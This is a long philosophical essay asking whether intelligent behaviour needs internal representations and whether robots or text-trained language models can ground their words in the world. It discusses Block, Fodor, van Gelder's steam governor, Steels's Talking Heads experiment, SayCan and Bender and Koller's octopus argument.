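Ned Block's lookup-table machine is the usual example used to argue that a machine's internal workings matter as well as its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block explains how programmers could in principle make one. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. The programmers list every conversation in which one side's remarks are always sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

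Block's machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovers the method will stop admiring the man for his brilliant moves.

Block extends the argument to robots. Suppose a robot's eye delivers pictures made of only 100 dots, each black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰, and about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences of ten pictures. Nobody could build a table with an entry for every sequence, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the number of sequences is finite, so a robot could in principle look up a suitable movement for each one, and it would step round chairs and run from fires just as a person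 would.

This is a convincing argument that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, but it gives less support to the claim that representations make the difference. Block says that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and admits that he can't say much about what this is. The machine stores a vast number of sentences, and its place in the table records the conversation so far. One could fairly say that it computes over representations, though very unintelligently. Someone who rejects representations can therefore accept Block's conclusion and look for the missing richness elsewhere.

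### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), Fodor proposed a way to tell which behaviour requires representation. He was answering critics who objected that if people's responses to their surroundings show that they have representations, the same could be said of a single-celled paramecium. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, notes that this slippery slope extends even to paper clips.

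Fodor's answer relies on the difference between properties that appear in laws of nature and properties that do not. The brightness of a light and the acidity of water are lawful properties. A law connecting acid with a paramecium's movements can explain why it backs away from acid. But being a crumpled shirt is not a lawful property. Crumpled shirts can be cotton or silk, plain or striped, and no physical quantity distinguishes them all from crumpled pillowcases. Yet a person can pick them out and iron them. On Fodor's view, the shirt's edges, colours and shadows affect her senses by lawful processes, and she infers from these features that it is a crumpled shirt. The resulting representation causes her to fetch the iron.

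The best argument that sensitive behaviour requires internal representations is probably that they explain why very different stimuli can have the same effect. This argument also doesn't commit us to attributing representations to paper clips, or even to many more complex things.

Critics object that the criterion is circular. Suppose a machine in a laundry sends a garment for ironing whenever its camera image contains more than a certain number of short, dark edges. We can explain everything the machine does as a response to edges, which are a lawful property, without mentioning crumpled shirts. In principle we could also explain the person's behaviour by the patterns of light that reach her eyes and their effects on her nerves. To say that she is responding to the shirt, we seem to need to know already that she represents it as a shirt, and if so, her response can't be our evidence that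 she has a representation.

*Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (Facchin, 2026) borrows a counterexample from the philosopher William Ramsey. The rate at which a car's spark plugs fire depends on a mixed set of conditions, including various pedal positions and the cruise control setting. The plugs respond in the same way to physically different causes without needing a representation. Silvers also thinks counterexamples leave Fodor's argument inconclusive.

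Changing the cues partly answers the charge of circularity. If someone prints a photograph of creases on a smooth shirt, the laundry machine will send it for ironing. A person can feel that the shirt is smooth and put it away, and she can find a crumpled shirt in the dark by touch. Her response follows the condition of the shirt when the cues change, and we can observe this without assuming anything about representations. A lookup table could produce the same behaviour, but it would be too large to fit in a skull. A much better explanation is that she has a single inner state that many different cues can trigger and many different actions can draw on.

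### Toys, tortoises and tin cans

The opposing case begins with machines that respond effectively to their surroundings despite having very simple internal workings. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides, starts with a toy insect that Alfred Lotka described in 1925. One of its feelers rests on the table and holds up the front of its body. When the feeler passes over the edge, the body drops, and a small wheel set crosswise touches the table and turns the toy away. The toy reliably avoids falling without containing a map of the table.

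Around 1950 the neurologist Grey Walter built a "tortoise", a wheeled robot controlled by a couple of vacuum tubes and some relays. In the dark its steering motor keeps turning, so it moves in loops and its light sensor scans the room. Light stops the turning and makes the robot drive faster towards the source. Very strong light makes it turn away. But when the battery runs low, the signal from the light sensor no longer reaches the level needed for turning away, so the robot continues into its brightly lit hutch, where it recharges.

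The tortoise even seems to recognise itself in a mirror. Its lamp is on while it scans and goes off when it heads for a light. In front of a mirror, it turns towards the reflection of its lamp, which switches the lamp off. It then loses its target and starts scanning again, and this repeated cycle makes it appear to dance.

Rodney Brooks brought this approach to AI in the 1980s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Earlier robots typically built a model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved, so they could fail if someone moved a chair in the meantime. Brooks built robots in layers that each connected sensing to action fairly directly, so a robot didn't need to remember where the chair was because it could look again. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while another made it wander, and some layers could override others.

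One robot from his laboratory collected empty drink cans from offices at night. It wandered around, avoiding furniture, until its camera detected the shape of a can, then drove to it. The arm began to reach out when the wheels stopped, because by then the robot was usually in front of a can. This happened without a command from a central controller.

Brooks's position was less extreme than the title of his paper "Intelligence without representation" suggests. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of that work, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He rejected explicit representations of goals and the models of traditional AI, which track every object individually, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". The can collector may well have had such a representation, since its camera signal carried information about cans, guided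 the wheels towards them and could wrongly indicate a can when the camera faced a jam jar.

### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder chose an example from the Industrial Revolution. A steam engine turns a flywheel, which drives other machinery and has to keep a steady speed although the load and the boiler pressure vary. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, reports van Gelder's comparison of two solutions. One is a computer that repeats these steps:

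1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the throttle valve.
4. Move the valve and start again.

The parts of this computer pass one another numbers that stand for speeds, pressures and valve settings.

The other solution is the governor usually attributed to James Watt. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel, and two hinged arms hang from it, each with a metal ball at the end. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which reduces the steam reaching the pistons and slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and let in more steam. The governor controls the speed without separate steps for measuring, calculating and acting.

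Physics describes the whole process with an equation for the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

d²θ/dt² = s² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here s is the speed of the spindle in radians per second, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction in the hinges. The first term on the right comes from the spinning, which pushes the balls outwards. The second comes from gravity, which pulls them down, and the third from friction. At a steady speed, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, which gives cos θ = g/(ls²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 39 degrees when the spindle makes 0.8 turns a second and at about 60 degrees when it makes one turn a second.

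Van Gelder gives two reasons to deny that the angle represents the speed, although it seems to. First, the arms control the valve, so the angle is a cause of the speed as well as an effect, and not simply a sign of it. Second, the angle matches the speed only while the speed is steady, and the governor matters most when the speed changes suddenly. If the engine loses part of its load and the spindle jumps from 0.8 turns a second to one, the arms are still at 39 degrees for a moment.

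Van Gelder prefers to call the governor and the engine dynamically coupled, meaning that each continuously affects how the other changes. The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine because the arms control the valve. He thinks the concept of representation is too simple to describe this relation and that much of cognition consists of similar interactions between brain, body and surroundings.

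Van Gelder's reasons for denying that the angle of the arms represents the flywheel's speed are not very strong. A driver's estimate of her speed is an effect of the speed and, through her foot on the pedal, a cause of it, but it is still an estimate of her speed. A thermometer carried from a warm room into a cold one gives a wrong reading for a minute, but it is still measuring temperature. In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel argued that the arms do represent the speed, because the valve can't respond to the flywheel directly and the arms put the flywheel's speed into a form the valve can use. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who had long liked van Gelder's argument concedes that Bechtel may be right on one point.

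In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri and colleagues (2020) rewrite the governor's equations as if the governor had a model of the engine and acted to reduce the errors in its predictions. The mathematics works, but they think the model exists only for an observer, and that virtually any system can be described this way. Bechtel's argument is better because he identifies a part, the arms, and explains what the rest of the machine uses it for.

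### Seeing and controlling

Human perception might also rely on coupling more than on internal models. The psychologist James Gibson held that the light reaching a moving animal contains much of the information it needs, so that the animal can pick it up directly, without inference. For example, if a ball approaches the eye at a constant speed, the time until it arrives equals the angle it fills in the visual field divided by the rate at which that angle grows. A ball 20 centimetres wide, 20 metres away and moving at 10 metres a second fills about 0.01 radians, and the angle grows by about 0.005 radians a second, which gives the correct time of two seconds. A catcher could use this ratio without estimating the ball's size, distance or speed.

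Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) defended the orthodox view that perception involves inference, which transforms mental representations. They objected that "direct pickup" explains nothing unless Gibson limits the properties that perceivers can pick up. Otherwise we could explain how someone recognises a shoe by saying that she picks up the property of being a shoe. The objection doesn't apply to the ratio for the ball, because we can say exactly what in the light carries the information, but nobody has found a comparable quantity for shoes.

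In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that seeing is a skilled way of exploring the world, guided by practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. As someone walks towards a chair, its image on her retina expands. When she turns her eyes to the left, the image shifts across the retina. When she shuts her eyes, the chair disappears from view, but a ticking clock sounds the same. On this account, seeing the chair consists in exploring it with a mastery of such rules, and an inner picture of the chair does not produce the experience.

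Experiments on change blindness fit the view that seeing depends on mastering the rules by which sensations change with movement. People often fail to notice a large change in a photograph, such as an engine disappearing from an aeroplane, if a brief flicker hides the moment of change. This suggests that they don't keep a complete inner picture, but they might store a good deal of detail and fail to compare it with the new picture. Mastery of the rules also needs some basis in the brain. If someone expects, before stepping towards a chair, that its image will expand, something in her already concerns what would happen if she moved.

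The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has argued that describing behaviour as the computation of a response to a stimulus covers only half of a loop. Actions also change what the animal senses next, and animals act to bring about those changes. A hungry animal eats, and its hunger fades. Cisek thinks that neglect of this loop made symbol grounding look mysterious. If an internal state helps meet an animal's needs, it already matters to the animal, and no one has to attach a meaning to it afterwards. This is a view about where representations get their meaning, and Cisek allows that organisms can have them, and even symbols. But he opposes the idea that behaviour is basically computation, with a body added.

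Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that basic minds have any content. They accept that evolution has shaped a frog's response to flies and that the response is directed at flies, but they don't think anything in the frog is true or false. On their view, truth and falsity arise only with shared practices such as language. Hutto and colleagues also argue that if all cognition required computation over contents, contents would have to exist before any social practice, because people need cognition to take part in one. A scientific theory of content, which they say is still missing, could then not rely on social practices.

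Defenders of teleosemantics reply that they have at least made a good start. Hutto and Myin hold that an internal state has content only if it can be correct in much the same way as a statement can. Someone who requires less, such as only that the state guides behaviour and can misfire, can accept nearly everything Hutto and Myin say about what frogs do and still call the frog's state a representation.

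### Things that are not there

The robots, the governor and the ball catcher all respond to something that is present. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, argue that such examples therefore can't support a general rejection of representations. They call a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or abstract. An absent thing sends no signal to guide behaviour. An abstract thing, in their sense, sends signals that are too varied or unruly to guide behaviour directly. Facchin gives the example of the pope's belongings, such as a ring, a robe and a staff, which look nothing alike and reflect no light that marks them as the pope's. Fodor's crumpled shirts pose the same problem, but Clark and Toribio's argument doesn't depend on his claim about laws of nature.

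One of Clark and Toribio's examples comes from macaques. A high-ranking female often decides a fight by supporting one side, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid picking fights with a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has ended. They are responding to a past event and to a fight that may never happen, and it is hard to see how they could do so without some lasting state that stands for the alliance. Clark and Toribio claim only that nobody has yet provided an explanation without representations, not that one is impossible.

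The governor cannot do anything like this. When the engine isn't turning, its arms hang down. Grey Walter's tortoise reaches its hutch only because the hutch is lit, and it couldn't set off early in anticipation of a flat battery that evening. O'Regan and Noë's account works much better for someone looking at a chair than for someone dreaming of one, because the dream contains no chair to explore. Cisek can explain why a hungry animal keeps searching for food it can't see, because the hunger is present, but hunger doesn't indicate where the food is. Hutto and Myin can allow contentful thoughts about absent things in people, who have language, but that doesn't help them explain the behaviour of macaques, which have none.

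Facchin replies that Clark and Toribio assume too much, because the surroundings may contain information about a thing even when it is absent. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at an airport about 60 kilometres north of Milan and wants to see the cathedral for the first time. She follows signs to the station, takes a train into the city, changes to the yellow underground line, counts three stops and gets out. She has no mental map of Milan, but she gets the information she needs from signs, maps and passers-by.

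This shows how much thinking people leave to their surroundings. It doesn't explain why Benedetta follows the signs to the underground and not those to the toilets, and Facchin says that it isn't meant to. He wants to remove an argument for representations, not to prove that there are none in her head. But her counting is a problem for him, because after the second stop there may be nothing in the carriage to show how many stops have passed. Something in Benedetta has to keep the count and make her stand up at the right moment, and it could be wrong if she dozed off. The macaques get even less help from their surroundings, because no sign shows them who groomed whom.

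John Krakauer, of the Johns Hopkins Hospital, thinks most intelligent behaviour needs no representation. He remarks that an arctic fox doesn't worry about what ice is. In his view, people do need representations for deliberate thought, such as contemplating black holes or inventing Narnia. That seems right about the extremes, but the macaque evidence suggests that some much simpler behaviour needs them too.

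### What the two sides still disagree about

Feedback and coupling explain the governor and the tortoise very well, and probably explain a large part of walking, reaching and catching. Representations explain behaviour better when an animal or machine acts on something hidden, past or merely possible, or treats very different stimuli as the same thing. So if self-correcting behaviour counts as sensitive, sensitive behaviour does not always require internal representations, unless the angle of the governor's arms also counts as one.

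Whether to count the governor's arms as a representation is mostly a question about words. Van Gelder and Bechtel agree about the spindle, the valve and the equation, and no experiment on a steam engine could show that one of them is mistaken. Each usage has a drawback. Bechtel's makes representations very common, perhaps too common to explain what is special about minds. *Computational Thinkers* makes a similar complaint about "computation". The slides describe a robot that finds and approaches a male cricket's song, choosing it by pitch and rhythm as a female cricket does. If the robot's simple circuit counts as computing, they argue, so does every causal process, and calling brains computers says nothing deep. If we instead reserve "representation" for states that stand in for absent things, we have no word for what the governor's arms have in common with a driver's estimate of her speed.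 Clark and Toribio suggest recognising many degrees and types of representation rather than asking for a yes or no.

The dispute with Hutto and Myin is about what correctness is. The two sides disagree about whether a history of success and failure is enough to make one of a frog's states false. The disagreement is not purely verbal, but an experiment could not easily settle it, because both sides can agree about everything the frog does and how its ancestors came to do it.

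The dispute about macaques, by contrast, is largely factual. If a macaque's brain contains a state that stands for the alliance, that state should outlast the grooming, change when the monkey sees new grooming, and affect several kinds of behaviour. If researchers disrupted it, the monkey should start choosing the wrong opponents.

Such a test is easier to run on a machine. Suppose someone puts a lid over the hamburger in front of the kitchen robot. If only the camera image guides the arm, the robot will stop or turn to something else that is round and brown. If it reaches under the lid, it may have a state that stands for the hidden hamburger, or the arm may just have kept moving. An engineer can find out which by blocking the direct path and seeing whether the robot goes around the obstacle, or by secretly removing the hamburger and seeing whether the robot still searches under the lid.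 She can also read the robot's memory, change the stored position and see whether the arm goes to the wrong place.

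## Whether robots have solved the grounding problem

An engineer can test whether the position stored in the kitchen robot's memory guides its arm by changing it and watching what the arm does. But if she also decided that this stored state should stand for a hamburger, its meaning could be hers and not the robot's. The computer scientist Luc Steels wanted machines that would develop their own categories and words for what they saw. He launched a large public experiment with such machines in 1999, and in 2008 he declared the symbol grounding problem solved.

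### One round of the guessing game

In the Talking Heads experiment, pairs of steerable cameras faced whiteboards with coloured shapes stuck to them. Programs called agents travelled over the internet and took turns controlling the cameras in several cities. The agents played a guessing game, and Steels (2015) sets out its rules in *The Talking Heads experiment*. Suppose two agents face a red square, a blue triangle and a green circle.

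1. One agent, the speaker, directs the other's attention to this part of the board and secretly picks a shape, say the red square.
2. Each agent divides its own camera image into segments and measures the colour, size and position of each.
3. The speaker looks for a category that fits the red square and nothing else in view. If it has none, it makes one, for example by splitting the range of possible redness into low and high.
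4. The speaker sends the word it most strongly associates with that category, or invents a word if it has none.
5. The hearer looks up the word, applies the category it associates with the word to its own image, and points by turning its camera towards a shape.
6. If the hearer has picked the red square, both agents strengthen the link they used and weaken its rivals. If not, they weaken the link, and the speaker points to the square. The hearer then guesses what the word might have meant.

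The agents started without any words or categories, and no agent could inspect another's. *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, reports that the agents played 400,000 games over four months in the summer of 1999. Nearly 2,000 agents created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but only about 100 words formed the core vocabulary. Eight words for colours, brightness and positions, including "wogglesplat" for left, accounted for about 80 per cent of use. During roughly the first half of the experiment, the agents generally succeeded in 70 to 80 per cent of their games.

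In simulations with 20 agents, no shared vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable. But once the agents had a vocabulary, they kept it even when pointing became unreliable again.

The word "bozopite" had two competing meanings for a long time, "large in area" and "wide", because shapes with a large area are usually wide too. After seeing enough tall, narrow shapes, the agents settled on "large in area". The frog's state was similarly ambiguous between flies and small, dark, moving things. The agents could resolve their ambiguity because the two meanings sometimes led them to different shapes, and choosing the wrong shape lost them the game.

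The game also gives some reason to think the words were about the shapes on the board rather than patterns in a camera. The two cameras viewed the board from different angles, so a word could succeed regularly only if it depended on something both could detect. Steels and colleagues found that very fine distinctions based on subtle variations in the light rarely spread through the population, because the light differed between angles.

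Members of the public could teach words to their agents. Three days after the launch, Steels noticed that "green" apparently meant red, and he began teaching his own agents "rouge", which became one of the eight main words. People supplied some of the words, but the games determined their meanings, since "green" could hardly have come to mean red otherwise.

### Ten agents and 1,269 colours

In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) studied colour naming more systematically with populations of ten simulated agents. The agents received measurements of the light reflected by real colour chips, rather than camera images. Each game used four chips from a set of 1,269.

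A new link between a word and a category started with a strength of 0.5. Suppose a hearer links its category for reddish colours to "bolima" with a strength of 0.6 and to "wabado" with a strength of 0.5. If it hears "bolima" and picks the right chip, "bolima" rises to 0.7 and "wabado" falls to 0.4. If it picks the wrong chip, "bolima" falls to 0.5. These small changes add up across a population because agents use successful words more often, which makes those words even more successful.

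The agents' success rate rose to 90 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for choosing among four chips at random. Steels and Belpaeme also measured how much the agents' colour categories differed in five separate populations. Lower numbers mean more similar categories.

| How the agents learned | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, by telling chips apart | 9.22 to 9.83 | 10.14 to 11.25 |
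| By also playing the guessing game | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.83 to 6.08 |

Agents that played the guessing game together developed nearly the same categories, but separate populations divided the same colour chips differently. All the agents had identical senses and learning methods, so the designers' choice of these did not determine which colours a word would cover.

In *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the colour study, Harnad objected that colours are not representative of other categories and that language is more than naming. The second objection seems right, because the agents could name a colour in front of them but, unlike the girl who learned "zebra" from a description, could not use the words they had to learn a new one.

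### The claim that the problem is solved

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, thinks that robots could already use grounded symbols in the early 1970s. The robot Shakey could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its programmers had decided what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and how the robot should detect each. Steels accepts that critics such as Searle had a point about such machines, because the meanings came from people.

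Steels makes the same complaint about robots that learn words from examples. People choose the examples and supply the words and categories, so he thinks this approach has not solved the problem and never will. His own agents make new categories when a game requires them, connect the categories to what their sensors detect, and negotiate words for them. He proposes their growing success as an objective test of his claim, arguing that they would have succeeded only by chance if they had not generated and coordinated meanings.

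His test is good evidence that the agents coordinated their words with things in front of them. It is weaker evidence that the meanings were their own, because perhaps only the programmers cared about success in the game.

### A ban on built-in meaning

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi set a strict requirement for any solution, the "zero semantical commitment condition". A machine may not start with any meanings installed, and nobody may supply them from outside. It may have sensors, motors and learning algorithms, provided that these don't already contain meanings.

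Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them broke this rule. If a network learns to pick out horses from a trainer's corrections, they argue, its category comes from the trainer. If it finds patterns without corrections, it still relies on biases its designers built in, and somebody has to check whether the patterns make sense. The argument about checking is weak, because inspecting what a network has learned does not put the pattern there.

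Steels's game was not among the eight proposals, but we can apply the same requirement to it.

| Part of the Talking Heads game | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Cameras and the list of things to measure | The engineers |
| Rules for taking turns and pointing | The engineers |
| Shapes on the board | The engineers and other people at the sites |
| The measure of success | The engineers |
| Which distinctions to draw | The agents |
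| Words | The agents and members of the public |
| Links between words and categories | The agents |

The day after the launch, Steels called the error rate at the Paris site "distressing". He simplified the scenes there because even people could not have played the game with them. This weakens his contrast with trained robots, since his agents also learned from situations that people had arranged, although nobody told them which distinctions to draw.

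At the workshop where Steels presented his claim, another researcher asked what he counted as innate. He said it was the "fundamental hardware", such as a memory that links words to meanings in both directions. Taddeo and Floridi's requirement allows both this and the cameras. Steels could add that the hearer succeeds just by pointing to the shape the speaker chose, so the measure of success doesn't specify any colours or positions. In the colour study, different populations met the same standard with different categories.

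This is a good answer about the categories, but it doesn't address the goal. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objects to Steels's test because the designers defined "communicative success" from outside, so we have to ask "'success' to whom?" Bringsjord (2015), in *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved*, still considered the problem open seven years after Steels's announcement.

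Müller also argues that no machine could meet Taddeo and Floridi's requirement. A system without goals can't do better or worse, so it can't use a symbol correctly or incorrectly. But goals must be built in or come from outside, and the requirement seems to forbid both. Taddeo and Floridi later proposed a machine without goals, whose internal states get their first meanings from the actions that accompany them. Müller replies that if it really has no goals, it has no more meaning than a sunflower turning towards the sun.

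He seems right that the requirement is too strong. Babies are born hungry, with eyes that evolution has shaped, and they learn nearly all their words from other people. If these facts don't stop a child's word "red" from being about red, similar facts about a machine can't be enough to show that its words are about nothing.

The agents still differ from living things in what happens when they fail. A frog that keeps missing flies will starve, but an agent that loses a game only has some of its scores reduced. Steels himself writes that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, such as for survival, keeping a job or social relations. Colours were important to his agents only for winning a game that somebody else had designed.

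### Robots that learn from people's movements

More recent robots mostly learn in the way that Steels thought would never solve the problem. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the current positions of a robot's joints, and produces movements. Examples include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and the models of the company Physical Intelligence. Their developers start with a network already trained on text and images, then train it on recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control.

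Suppose in one recording the instruction is "pick up the hamburger" and the operator moves the arm towards a hamburger on a tray. The network receives the instruction, the images and the joint positions, and predicts the next short movement. Training compares this prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. In other recordings the hamburger lies somewhere else, or the instruction is to pick up the cup next to it. To predict all these movements well, the network has to combine the word with the part of the image that shows the right object, and use the result to guide the arm.

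This kind of training rewards the network for moving as the operator did, and only indirectly for getting the hamburger. If the operator knocked the hamburger off the tray, the network would learn from that too, unless someone removed the recording.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a method that connects training more closely to results. The robot practises a task on its own, and people sometimes step in to correct it. Another network learns from the outcomes of these attempts to estimate whether each movement brought the robot nearer to finishing. Training then favours the movements that helped. The company used this method to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. It reported that on some of the hardest tasks, the robot got more than twice as much done in the same time and failed about half as often.

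Google DeepMind had reported comparable progress in March 2025. It further trained versions of Gemini Robotics on long, delicate tasks, such as folding an origami fox. These versions succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average, and packed a lunch box correctly in every trial.

These robots do worse than the Talking Heads by Steels's standard, because people supplied their words, their tasks and most of their examples. Yet they can do far more with the things their words name. This suggests that Steels's standard concerns how a language could begin rather than whether a word refers to anything. A child who learns "cup" from her parents can use the word to refer to cups even though she did not invent the category.

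### Language models that send commands

A robot can also follow instructions if a language model sends commands to a separate controller. In 2022, researchers at Google built a system of this kind called SayCan. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The system chose the skill with the highest score:

score = P(the description is a useful next step | the instruction) × P(the skill will succeed | the robot's current situation)

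The language model supplied the first probability, and a network trained on the robot's experience supplied the second. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The language model might give 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "go to the table". If the sponge is on the table and the robot is across the room, its chance of success might be 0.1 for picking up the sponge and 0.9 for going to the table. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the table first. The researchers reported that the system chose a correct sequence of skills 84 per cent of the time and carried it out successfully 74 per cent of the time.

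SayCan as a whole connected the word "sponge" with sponges, but its language model had no contact with them. If an engineer had swapped two labels, so that "pick up the sponge" made the arm pick up an apple, the language model would have given the same probabilities as before. A vision-language-action model trains one network on words, images and movements together, so reaching for the apple when told to pick up the sponge would count as an error during training.

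The contrast is smaller when a language model receives a new camera image after every command. It can detect that the arm is holding an apple instead of a sponge and send a different command. The whole system then responds to sponges, even though no one trained the language model and the controller together.

### What success does not settle

Robots trained in this way are good evidence that learning can connect a machine's states to things in the world. Their states can be wrong, as the kitchen robot's state for hamburgers can, because training favoured states that led to success.

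What such a state refers to depends on which differences affected success. Suppose the trainers count an attempt as successful if something that looks like a hamburger reaches the plate. That training gives no reason to say the state represents hamburgers rather than hamburger-shaped objects, some of which might be plastic. If customers eat the food and their complaints affect the training, the difference between beef and plastic matters, much as the tall, narrow shapes mattered for "bozopite".

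A higher success rate would not answer Searle's objection, because the man in the robot's head would understand no more even if the robot never failed. Müller thinks engineers can work on reproducing what meaning enables people to do. He treats how anything physical gives rise to meaning as a separate problem, which he thinks involves conscious experience.

His question about success also remains. The robot folds shirts because a company wanted folded shirts, and it would have no more at stake if it folded them all perfectly. That is a good reason to doubt that shirts matter to the robot, but a weaker reason to doubt that its states are about shirts, because a state can misrepresent where a sleeve is even if the robot loses nothing as a result.

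## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

A folding robot's states at least depend on the shirts in front of it. A language model that has only received text has no such link, so it is harder to explain how its word "shirt" could refer to shirts. Hilary Putnam imagined such a machine in *Reason, Truth and History*, long before anyone could build one. The machine converses well enough to pass Turing's test, but it has no sense organs and can do nothing except converse.

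### Two machines talking about apples

Putnam observed that people's talk about apples connects with apples in two directions. Language entry rules, as he called them, lead from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple". Language exit rules lead from "I am going to buy some apples" to a trip to the shop. The machine has only rules that lead from words to other words. Putnam wrote that two such machines talking to each other would carry on even if the rest of the world disappeared. He thought their remarks no more referred to apples than an ant's track in the sand that looks like Winston Churchill depicts him.

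The machine does have one causal connection with apples, because its designers had seen some. Putnam thought this too weak for reference, since the machine would chat about apples in the same way if there were none left. That reason can't be quite right, because a sailor who has been out of contact for a month may still talk about a bridge at home that collapsed last week. Her remarks are false because they are still about the bridge. But she would change her mind if she saw the ruins, whereas Putnam's machine would go on producing the same remarks whatever happened to apples, unless somebody typed in the change.

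### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

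A doesn't notice during everyday chat that O is replying in B's place. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, O can get by with a compliment, because B replied to similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller think O would have nothing useful to say, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

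They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises their definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or mouth movements. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

The argument doesn't depend on the bear, which only makes the story vivid. O fails partly because the only two people it has heard had never needed to fight a bear. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies. Today's chatbots, whose training text includes plenty of advice about bears, answer it sensibly. A defender of the argument can say that the quality of the advice doesn't prove whether a system grasps meaning, but then bad advice can't be used as proof that it doesn't.

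The argument depends on inferring "O receives nothing that connects form with the world" from "O receives only form". But A and B mention coconuts when they have found some, eaten some or run out, so the pattern of pulses in the cable carries information about what happens on the islands, even though the pulses are nothing like coconuts. Whether this information is enough to give O the meanings of the words is still an open question.

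### What assertions can reveal

William Merrill and colleagues formalized part of this problem mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They started from the fact that some text contains indirect evidence about meaning. A programmer who writes a line asserting that two expressions are equal presumably expects them to be equal, so a reader who knows neither value still learns that they match.

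Let ⟦e | c⟧ be the value of the expression e in the context c. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can ask about any two expressions in any context and always gets a true answer:

A(e, e′ | c) = 1 if ⟦e | c⟧ = ⟦e′ | c⟧, and 0 otherwise

The learner has to represent each expression so that it can later tell, without asking again, whether two expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues proved that it can always do this if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. To represent "2 + 3", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each has the same value as "2 + 3". It stops at the first yes, which is for "5". The search must end, because it would eventually reach "2 + 3" itself. The learner also represents "4 + 1" by "5", so it can tell that the two expressions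 are equal.

The proof fails when an expression's value can vary with its context, as with variables in programs and "it" and "here" in English. Suppose a language contains a symbol M for some fixed number, and programs that test whether n is less than M. The learner may ask about every n up to 1,000 and be told each time that n is less than M, but M could still be 1,001 or infinite. However many questions the learner asks before it settles on a representation, that representation can be wrong about some later program. So for some classes of languages, no procedure can recover all the facts about which expressions have the same meaning.

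The negative result gives critics of language models little support, because it concerns perfect recovery for a whole class of languages, which people don't manage either. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite later work by Merrill and others as evidence that real models do learn which sentences follow from which from patterns in text. The positive result supports the models' defenders less than it seems to, because it assumes a learner with unlimited time and a source that always gives true answers, and even then the learner finds out only which expressions match. The learner would get the same answers if "5" stood for six and every other value shifted in the same way, as with Putnam's permutation.

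### Words that arrive with a history

Perhaps a speaker doesn't have to work out what a word refers to. In the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke described how a name spreads. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from person to person until it reaches people who never met its bearer. They refer to him because of this chain, however little they know about him. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist still refers to him by using his name, even though that description fits many people. A speaker can also refer to someone while holding false beliefs about him. The only thing many people believe about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but these people still refer to Peano when they use his name.

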